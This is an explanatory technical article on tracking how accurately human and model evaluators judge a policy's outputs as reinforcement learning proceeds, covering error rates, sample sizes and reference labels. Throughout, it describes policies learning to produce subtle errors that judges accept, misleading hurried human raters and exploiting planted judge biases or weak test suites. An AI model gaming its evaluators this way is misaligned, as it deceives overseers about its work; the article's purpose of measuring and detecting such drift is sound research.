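# Tracking Human and Model Evaluator Accuracy on Policy Outputs Across Training

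## What is being tracked and why it changes during training

Large language models learn part of their behaviour from evaluators. An evaluator, which can be a person, another model or a program, judges what the model writes, and training makes the kinds of output it rates highly more common. Evaluators make mistakes, and how often they do depends on the outputs they judge. Suppose a team tests a language model judge on a few thousand sample solutions and finds that its verdicts match an answer key 90% of the time. The team then trains a new model on the judge's verdicts for several hundred steps and still reports the judge's accuracy as 90%. That figure was measured on the sample solutions. By the end of training the new model writes a different kind of solution, on which nobody has checked the judge against an answer key.

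Tracking an evaluator means repeating the comparison throughout training, each time on fresh outputs from the model being trained. Few people do this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers, and almost every error rate it collected came from a fixed set of outputs. Such a test cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimisation, as *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) points out for judges of harmful content. The difference in accuracy between fixed and fresh outputs can be large enough to matter. The evaluator of mathematical proofs in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) was right 87.8% of the time on a benchmark and 81.7% of the time on the proofs the model was writing 250 steps into training.

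### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. A prompt therefore has many possible responses, each with its own probability, and sampling draws one of them. Training changes these probabilities. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training, which lets someone later sample new outputs from that version and mark them.

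Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example replies. In the second, the developers sample pairs of replies from this model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. The fit usually assumes that the probability of people preferring reply *a* to reply *b* depends only on the difference between the replies' scores, and equals $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a wide gap gives near certainty. In the third stage, the policy writes replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of replies that scored well. The slightly changed policy then writes the next batch.

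People compare replies only in the second stage, and the replies they see there come from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this mismatch the centre of their analysis. The replies that reach the reward model resemble the ones it learned from at the first update, and typically only then. Developers commonly restrain the drift with a penalty, so that the policy maximises

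$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy it started from. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A high price keeps the policy close to replies that the reward model knows, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

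Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the code that the policy wrote. In the version that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

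$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the checker accepts three of eight answers to an arithmetic problem, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.29 as the two correct ones. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

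Real training runs combine these methods. Lambert gives three examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the three-stage pattern, with about 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model, added a short stage with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1's training made that stage large and ended with a mixture of checkable problems and reward models. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models, each with separate reinforcement learning, and merge them into one. A single product can therefore depend on several evaluators, each scoring outputs from a different policy than the one it was tested on.

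### Four kinds of evaluator

A human evaluator reads the output, perhaps tries it out, and judges it, usually with little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and ten minutes for a computer program. Under such conditions people take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. Earlier studies cited in the paper also found that people approved flawed replies that were assertive, flattering or long.

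A reward model gives each reply a numerical score, which is meaningful mainly in comparison with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. The score is based only on patterns in people's past choices, so it is not an independent check on whether a reply is true.

A model judge is a general language model with a grading instruction. The prompt may include a list of criteria, a correct answer to compare with, or neither. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave the judge only a school mathematics problem, a proposed solution, and the question of whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's next word. The judge passed one solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. Only the last line was wrong, and the whole read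 like a competent solution.

Programs are the most predictable of the four, but they can also give wrong results. An answer checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". A test suite accepts a broken program if no test runs the broken part. Even Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows, verifies just the formal statement it is given, which may not express the problem its author intended.

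Any evaluator can be used inside the training loop to supply the reward, or outside it to assess the result. Its accuracy can change in either case.

### Correctness, human rating and training reward

Wen and colleagues use separate symbols for three easily confused things that people mean when they call an output good. $R^*$ is true correctness, which is what the developers want. $R^{\mathrm{human}}$ is the rating that a person gives in practice. $R^{\mathrm{train}}$ is the reward that the policy receives during training, which is used because asking a person to rate every output would cost far too much.

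Their programming experiment measured all three. A program had $R^* = 1$ if it passed every test that the benchmark supplied, about 34 on average. $R^{\mathrm{human}}$ was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes and could write tests. The researchers designed $R^{\mathrm{train}}$ to imitate the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, so a program earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A program that handles short inputs correctly but crashes on long ones would earn the full training reward, and a hurried student may well approve it, even though it is wrong.

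Training optimizes the policy only for the training reward. The human rating and true correctness rise with the reward to the extent that they agree with it on the policy's current outputs. Wen and colleagues argue that the reward inherits people's weaknesses because developers derive it from people's judgments, so a policy that gains reward through such a weakness may also gain people's approval. They also note that this need not happen, because the policy never receives the human rating during training, and whatever works on the reward would have to carry over to people who took no part in training. Many known exploits do not carry over. For example, a summary can score well on an automatic measure of word overlap and be plainly unreadable. Experiments are needed to determine whether the exploits that arise in ordinary RLHF carry over.

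An automatic checker lets the training reward represent correctness directly, without a human rating in between. The checker can still be wrong, so we can ask, as we would of a person, how often its verdict differs from the truth. In practice, the verdict is compared with a reference label, which has to come from something obtainable, such as an answer key, a full test suite or the judgment of experts without a time limit.

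### Evaluator error at step t

Let $D$ be a fixed collection of prompts, $\pi_t$ the policy after $t$ training steps, $E(x,y)$ the evaluator's verdict on output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R^*(x,y)$ the reference label. The evaluator's error at step $t$ is the probability that the two differ:

$$\varepsilon_t = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\left[E(x,y) \neq R^*(x,y)\right].$$

Accuracy at step $t$ is $1-\varepsilon_t$. A reward model scores replies rather than accepting them, so Ackermann and colleagues define its accuracy over pairs of replies drawn from the current policy for the same prompt. Accuracy is then how often the reward model ranks the two replies in the same order as the reference does.

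The subscript on $\pi_t$ does all the work here. Write $e(x,y)=1$ where the evaluator is wrong about an output and 0 where it is right. Then

$$\varepsilon_t = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e(x,y).$$

If the judge and the answer key stay the same, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same output, then $e$ stays the same. Whether the judge is right about a particular solution doesn't change between step 0 and step 500. The average still changes because the policy changes how often it produces each solution.

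Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of short solutions and 55% of long ones, and the policy at first writes nine short solutions for every long one. The judge's overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so its accuracy is 90%. If training raises the share of long solutions to 40%, the error rate becomes 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 55% = 25%. Accuracy falls to 75% even though the judge's error rates on short and long solutions haven't changed. If training instead made long solutions rarer, the same judge's accuracy would rise.

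A test on old outputs therefore becomes outdated. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which deals with robots and driving systems that learn from their own attempts, describes the general pattern, in which the judge inside the loop is reliable on the data it was fitted to and less reliable as the loop moves the policy away from that data. In some projects the evaluator changes as well, because the developers refit the reward model or, as in the case Lee and colleagues studied, a company releases a new version of a commercial judge. $E$ then needs its own subscript, and a drop in accuracy could come from a change in either the policy or the evaluator.

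### How this differs from a dataset with wrong labels

Most machine learning research on wrong labels concerns error rates that stay fixed during training, so measuring them once is enough. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas et al., 2026) describes the standard setting. Each item has a true class $Y$ and a recorded class $\widetilde{Y}$, and a table of probabilities $T_{i,j} = P(\widetilde{Y}=i \mid Y=j)$ gives the chance that an item of class $j$ is labeled $i$. The learner gets independent samples from one noisy distribution. If annotators marked 10% of the dogs in a photo collection as cats, that share stays at 10% however good the classifier becomes. Someone who estimates the table well can therefore use it to correct for the errors throughout training.

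Richer versions let the noise vary from item to item. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes an instance-dependent model in which the table becomes a function $T(X)$ of the item, so blurred photos, for example, can have worse labels than sharp ones. This model describes a frozen judge quite well on any single output. But the policy writes the outputs that the judge labels next, so training can change the items being labeled, which doesn't happen when a classifier trains on a fixed collection of photos.

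The learner's influence matters most when the learner can find out where the errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalised the problem that an agent may come to prefer situations in which a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward although the true reward is small. Gupta and Joshi distinguish this from harmless-looking noise by what the error depends on. If a checker flips verdicts at random, the policy learns more slowly but can't learn to cause the flips, because they don't depend on anything in the answer. If the error depends on the answer's format or on some phrase in it, the policy can learn to produce that format or phrase.

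A policy's outputs can change during training in two ways that make the evaluator less accurate. First, they can become harder to check. For example, a more capable policy may write longer and more intricate arguments in which a mistake is difficult to spot, even though nothing in training rewarded the mistake. Second, training can favour errors that the evaluator accepts, because an accepted mistake earns the same reward as a correct answer and the next update makes it more likely.

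## Choosing the error rates, checkpoints and sample size

The evaluator accepts more wrong outputs when the policy's mistakes become harder to spot or when training favours mistakes that the evaluator misses. The overall error $\varepsilon_t$ tracks this poorly because it adds wrongly accepted outputs to wrongly rejected ones. The weight of each kind of error depends on how often the policy is right, which also changes during training.

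### Error rates and what they hide

An evaluator that accepts or rejects each output can make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Four other measures follow from these rates, two of them with the help of $c$, the share of the policy's outputs that are correct:

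$$\text{accuracy} = c\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-c)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

$$\text{wrong share of accepted outputs} = \frac{(1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{(1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR} + c\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}$$

$$J = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{2} = \frac{J+1}{2}$$

$J$ is Youden's index, which comes from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones. Balanced accuracy is the same measure rescaled so that guessing scores 50%, and neither depends on $c$.

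Suppose a judge has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, and training raises the share of correct outputs from 40% to 70%. The table compares a judge whose error rates stay the same with one whose FPR rises to 45% during training.

| | Start: 40% correct, FPR 30% | End: 70% correct, FPR 30% | End: 70% correct, FPR 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 84% | 79.5% |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 33% | 12.5% | 18% |
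| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 72.5% |
| $J$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Share of all outputs accepted | 54% | 72% | 76.5% |

In the last column, plain accuracy is higher than at the start, although the judge now accepts a 50% larger share of the wrong outputs. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong has also fallen, because the policy makes fewer mistakes. People who use the accepted outputs care about that share, but it mostly reflects the policy's progress. Only balanced accuracy and $J$ show that the judge has got worse.

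The same distortion can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because harmless responses outnumber violations eleven to one, but A has the higher $J$, 0.61 against 0.49.

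Collot and colleagues favour $J$ because it measures how much of a real difference between two models shows up in the judge's verdicts. If the share of correct outputs rises by $\Delta c$ and the error rates stay the same, the share that the judge accepts rises by $J \times \Delta c$. In the table, a true gain of 30 points appears as 18 points with the unchanged judge and 22.5 points with the judge that gets worse, so the judge's decline makes the policy appear to improve faster.

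### How J affects learning

When the evaluator supplies the reward, $J$ also determines how much the policy can learn from it. Assume for now that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. Correct outputs then earn an average reward of 1 − FNR and wrong ones an average of FPR. Gupta and Joshi write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + (1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR})\, r^*,$$

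where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves $J$ as the multiplier on the difference between right and wrong. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, correct outputs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. The gap is 0.6, where a perfect evaluator would give 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive from this an equation for $w$, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly:

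$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, which GRPO divides by. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether training improves the policy. When $J$ is above 0, wrong answers become rarer. At 0, the evaluator accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, say 60% of each, and the policy drifts without learning what is correct. Below 0, wrong outputs receive more reward than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse.

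When $J$ is above 0, its size mainly affects how fast the model learns. Rad and colleagues calculate that learning at $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect evaluator. They tested the theory by training a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward. As predicted, performance improved when $J$ was above 0 and declined when it was below 0.

Two evaluators with the same $J$ can still differ in quality. Gupta and Joshi report from those experiments that at $J = 0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors. They also cite Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the resulting $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

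$J$ can also stay the same while both rates change. If a judge becomes more lenient, and its FPR rises from 30% to 45% while its FNR falls from 20% to 5%, $J$ stays at 0.5. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions, and both rates moved in these directions as the models writing the solutions got stronger. The checkers rejected far fewer of the wrong solutions and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. Anyone tracking an evaluator should therefore report FPR and FNR separately, with $J$ or balanced accuracy as a summary.

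### Selection among wrong outputs

Balanced accuracy and $J$ depend on the kinds of wrong outputs the policy produces, but not on how many there are. Suppose the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong outputs with an obvious mistake and 60% of those with a subtle one. If 80% of the policy's wrong outputs have an obvious mistake and 20% have a subtle one, the FPR is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

Suppose training now makes each kind of output more or less common in proportion to how often the evaluator accepts it, as would happen if the policy learned to imitate exactly the accepted outputs. Obvious mistakes get a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and subtle ones 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so subtle mistakes now make up 60% of wrong outputs. The FPR becomes 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40%. After a second round, subtle mistakes make up 90% and the FPR is 55%, even though the evaluator would still give each output the same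 verdict as before.

A short formula gives the size of the jump. If $a$ is the probability that the evaluator accepts a particular wrong output, the FPR is the average of $a$ over the wrong outputs, and one round of reweighting changes it to

$$\mathrm{FPR}' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a]} = \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In the example, the variance is 0.04, so the first round raises the FPR by 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. If the evaluator accepted every wrong output with the same probability, the variance would be zero and selection could not raise the FPR. The FPR can rise no higher than the evaluator's acceptance rate for the wrong outputs it accepts most often, which is 60% here. Other training algorithms take steps of a different size, but Rad and colleagues also compare GRPO to natural selection, because kinds of output with above-average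 reward become more common and the rest become rarer.

The policy can improve in every round while the evaluator's FPR rises. Suppose half the policy's outputs are correct at the start and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs. The same two rounds raise the share of correct outputs to 82% and then 91%. Wrongly accepted outputs fall from 10% of all outputs to 7% and then 5%, while the FPR rises from 20% to 55%.

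*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked for such growth in training runs where the test suites let some wrong programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two of three families and fell slightly in the third, as the theory predicts when $J$ is well above 0. This is reassuring about the reward, but the suites could still have accepted a growing fraction of the wrong programs that remained. In the example above, that fraction nearly triples while the share Zhang tracked falls.

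### Choosing checkpoints and drawing the sample

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure both error rates, or $J$ and its margin of error, on outputs from the policy itself, once before training and once after it. Two measurements can show that the error rates changed, but not when, and they miss a decline that later reverses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases that researchers had planted in judges, so the whole onset could fall between two measurements taken 500 steps apart. Saving a checkpoint takes little effort compared with labelling outputs. A sensible plan is to save many checkpoints, measure the first, the last and a few fixed points between them, and measure the others if a change appears.

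The team should choose the prompts before training, keep them out of the training data and use the same ones at every checkpoint. If the prompts changed each time, a harder batch could lower the measured accuracy even if the evaluator had not got worse. Using held-out prompts also avoids answers that the policy has memorised. However, held-out prompts don't directly measure the evaluator's error on the training prompts, where it assigns reward, so a smaller sample of those is worth adding.

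Once the outputs have reference labels, the evaluator should judge equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 outputs contains only about 20 wrong ones, and only those can be used to estimate the FPR. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 solutions to each problem and gave their checkers eight, four correct and four wrong where possible. If a very hard problem had fewer than four correct solutions, they used all of them and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. They did the reverse for very easy problems.

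Human evaluators should also not know which checkpoint an output came from, since someone who expects the trained model to be better may check its outputs less carefully. No one should see a question twice. A person who has already worked out the answer will judge the next output on that question more easily, and the effect of this practice would look like a change in the outputs. Each person can still judge outputs from every checkpoint, as long as the questions differ.

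People also learn the task, tire, or settle into a more lenient standard over the weeks of a study. If they judge all the outputs from early checkpoints first and all the late ones last, these changes look like effects of the model's training. Mixing early outputs into the later sessions separates the two. Any difference between early and late outputs within one session then comes from the outputs themselves. If verdicts on early outputs change between the first week and the last, the people have changed. The same method detects a change in a commercial model judge after its provider updates it without notice.

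*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test on two samples of the same model, which would also work well here. The test would involve drawing two samples from one checkpoint and analysing them as if they came from different checkpoints. If clear differences in FPR keep appearing, the problem is in the sampling or the statistics.

### Correcting for the balanced sample

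In a sample that is half correct and half wrong, ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and the wrong share of accepted outputs is usually far too high. With an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 10%, a third of the accepted outputs in the sample are wrong. If the policy is actually right 80% of the time, the formulas at the start of this section show that only 11% of accepted outputs are wrong and that the evaluator's accuracy is 83%. The team therefore needs to record $c$ from the full set of labelled outputs before balancing.

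Balancing within each prompt causes a less obvious distortion. If a hard problem has 2 correct solutions out of 64 and an easy one has 60, the scheme of Zhou and colleagues samples both correct solutions from the hard problem and four from the easy one. Each sampled correct solution then represents 1 solution on the hard problem and 15 on the easy one. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers reject correct solutions more often on hard problems, so an unweighted average would overstate the FNR on the policy's actual outputs. Weighting each sampled output by the number it represents corrects this.

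Weighting cannot correct for changes in how people judge. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for a forbidden item in a baggage scan. People needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare than when half the images contained one, so they missed more. This shift was large (1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Feedback after every image made the shift larger.

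A person reviewing a policy that is right 95% of the time is also looking for rare targets, and may miss more errors than a balanced test suggests. But the evidence comes from images, and Caruso and colleagues note that the effect reverses in some classification tasks without feedback. A small extra group of evaluators who judge correct and incorrect outputs in their natural proportions would show how large the effect is. Balancing the test helps when comparing checkpoints because it keeps errors from becoming rarer in the test as the policy improves. Withholding feedback until the study ends is another simple safeguard.

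### The number of outputs

Suppose a team wants to detect a rise in FPR from 30% to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (this chance is the test's power). The usual formula for two independent samples gives the number of wrong outputs needed at each checkpoint:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

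With $p_1 = 0.30$, $p_2 = 0.45$ and their average $\bar{p} = 0.375$, $n$ is about 162. If the policy is right 80% of the time, it has to write about 810 outputs to produce 162 wrong ones. All 810 need reference labels, although the evaluator judges only the 162 wrong outputs and an equal number of correct ones.

A policy that is right 95% of the time has to write about 3,240 outputs to yield the same 162 mistakes, so the evaluator becomes harder to check as the policy improves. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,380 wrong outputs per checkpoint, or 6,900 outputs from a policy that is right 80% of the time. If a study with 50 wrong outputs per checkpoint finds no significant change, that is weak evidence that there was none.

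These calculations approximate the sampling error by a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation gives poor estimates of uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred data points, a range that includes 162. Simulating the planned study is a useful check. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, offers both the formula and a simulation that can account for questions that are hard for both models.

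### Outputs that share a prompt or an evaluator

The figure of 162 assumes that each verdict is a separate piece of evidence. Eight outputs to one prompt are not, since an evaluator that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge others. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this on nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, scored by rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53. With $k$ outputs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of outputs is

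$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which for eight outputs and $\rho = 0.53$ is 1.7.

At that correlation, a team that takes eight wrong outputs from each prompt needs about 763 wrong outputs to match the information in 162 independent ones. With two per prompt, it needs about 248. The budget is therefore better spent on more prompts than on more outputs per prompt. Xin points out that part of the correlation may come from some prompts being harder, but this doesn't change the planning, because shared difficulty reduces the information in the sample just as much. The correlation may well differ for a model judge or a person, so a pilot study should estimate it.

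Ignoring such clusters makes results look more certain than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage instead of treating them all as independent. The disposition-drift study, which resamples whole questions to avoid this problem, cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

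Verdicts from the same person form clusters too, because some people are stricter than others. If each evaluator judges 20 wrong outputs and the correlation within a person's verdicts is 0.1, the formula gives 162 verdicts an effective sample size of 56. Using more evaluators with fewer outputs each would help. Giving everyone the same mix of checkpoints also helps, because a lenient person then raises the early and late FPR by similar amounts, which largely cancel in the difference. The analysis should resample both prompts and people, or use a regression with a separate term for each. With a single model judge there is no sample of evaluators, so the result applies only to that judge.

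### Comparing the same prompts

Using the same prompts at each checkpoint allows a paired test, which compares the two verdicts on each prompt instead of two overall averages, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Miller calculates that if two models' scores on the same questions correlate at 0.5, pairing can reduce the variance of the difference by a third. In that example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 questions.

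A paired comparison of the FPR can use only prompts that the policy answered wrongly at both checkpoints. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the evaluator accepted both wrong outputs on 20 prompts, only the early one on 10, only the late one on 25, and neither on 45. The FPR has then risen from 30% to 45%. The standard error of this 15-point difference is 5.7 points with the paired calculation, compared with 6.8 points for two separate samples of 100. Only the 35 prompts on which the verdicts differ provide evidence of a change. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 if the FPR had not changed, which here is about 0.01.

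The paired test, however, leaves out every prompt that the policy has learned to answer, and the prompts it still gets wrong late in training tend to be hard. The FPR over all wrong outputs at each checkpoint therefore remains the main result. If that FPR has risen but the paired difference is close to zero, the remaining mistakes may simply be on prompts where errors were always hard to spot.

### Repeated testing during a run

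A team that tests for a decline at every checkpoint is more likely to find one by chance. If it compares five later checkpoints with the first, each at the 5% level, the risk of at least one false alarm can be as high as 23%. Holm's correction, which evalci applies across all comparisons, limits that risk to 5%. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on up to 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

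Holm's method needs all the p-values at once, so it suits an analysis after training. For decisions during the run, the simplest rule is to divide 5% by the number of planned comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.01 for each of five comparisons. In the example, this stricter threshold raises the number of wrong outputs needed per checkpoint from 162 to about 242, which is a reason not to plan more tests than necessary.

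Adding verdicts to one growing sample and testing it again after each batch also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test uses the 5% level, the risk is 8% with two looks at the data, 14% with five and 25% with twenty (Pocock, 1978, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*). Medical trials have standard ways to control this risk. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023), the Pocock rule for five evenly spaced looks requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 at the last look. If the timing of the looks is uncertain, an alpha-spending function sets in advance how much of the 5% risk may be used by the time a given share of the data has arrived.

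Some teams will want to check the results after every batch, or even every verdict. Anytime-valid methods control the false-alarm risk no matter how often a team checks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compared six equally good models and checked the results 200 times. Conventional methods wrongly found a difference in 30 to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the anytime-valid test.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes such tests as bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. For an FPR that is supposed to be 30%, a bettor could start with 1 unit and multiply it by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 whenever the evaluator accepts a wrong output, and by 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 whenever it rejects one. If the FPR is still 30%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the FPR has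 risen to 45%, the bettor typically reaches 20 units after about 60 wrong outputs.

The guarantee requires independent verdicts, so each prompt can supply only one output. It also requires the team to know the starting FPR well. The bettor loses money while the evaluator is still performing normally. After 100 wrong outputs at an FPR of 30%, the bettor typically has about 0.01 units left, so the test would be slow to detect a later rise. Starting a new bet at each checkpoint avoids this, but each bet then needs a higher target. With five checkpoints, the target must be 100 units to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

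## Getting reference labels to score the evaluator against

The sample-size calculations above assume that every reference label is correct, but every source produces some wrong labels. The table lists the main sources, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | Tasks where it exists | Main cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or hidden test suite | Mathematics with a definite answer, programming, multiple choice | Writing and auditing the key or tests, then very little per output | Rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, accepting programs that fail only in untested cases |
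| Experts with no time limit, or several experts per output | Tasks on which experts mostly agree | Hours of skilled work | Misreading, gaps in knowledge, real disagreement |
| Panel of stronger models | Tasks that the panel judges better than the evaluator does | Several model calls per output | Mistakes that the models share with each other and with the evaluator |
| One designated "gold" model | Experiments that define quality as this model's verdict | One model call per output | Approving outputs that exploit the gold model's own weaknesses |

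### Answer keys and test suites

An answer key needs a program to compare answers with it, and this program causes many of the errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers. The settings also matter a great deal, since four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

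The answer key can also be wrong. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, have errors. One study inspected a sample of database queries and found errors in 62% of them.

Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests doesn't always help, because the new tests can be faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the correct patch. In another study, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones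 were wrong, so a person should look at the program when two suites disagree.

If the evaluator is a test suite, the reference has to be a fuller suite that isn't used in training. Wen and colleagues, for example, rewarded programs for passing two tests and graded them on the whole suite.

### How a faulty reference distorts the false positive rate

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones throughout training. The reference is an answer checker that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 10% of correct ones. This is realistic, since Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker with almost exactly these error rates on a set of competition problems. The checker labels the correct answers it rejects as wrong, so when the judge rightly accepts most of them, each counts as a false positive. The table shows the result for 1,000 outputs.

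| Share of outputs that are correct | Truly wrong | Correct but labelled wrong | Accepted by the judge among both | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | 40 | 180 + 36 | 34% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 60 + 72 | 47% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 30 + 81 | 58% |

The judge appears to get much worse during training, but only the policy has changed. If $m$ is the share of correct outputs that the reference rejects, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, then

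$$\text{measured FPR} = \frac{(1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR} + c\,m\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{(1-c) + c\,m}.$$

As the share of correct outputs $c$ rises, mislabelled outputs make up more of the supposed mistakes, so even a small $m$ can produce a false alarm late in training.

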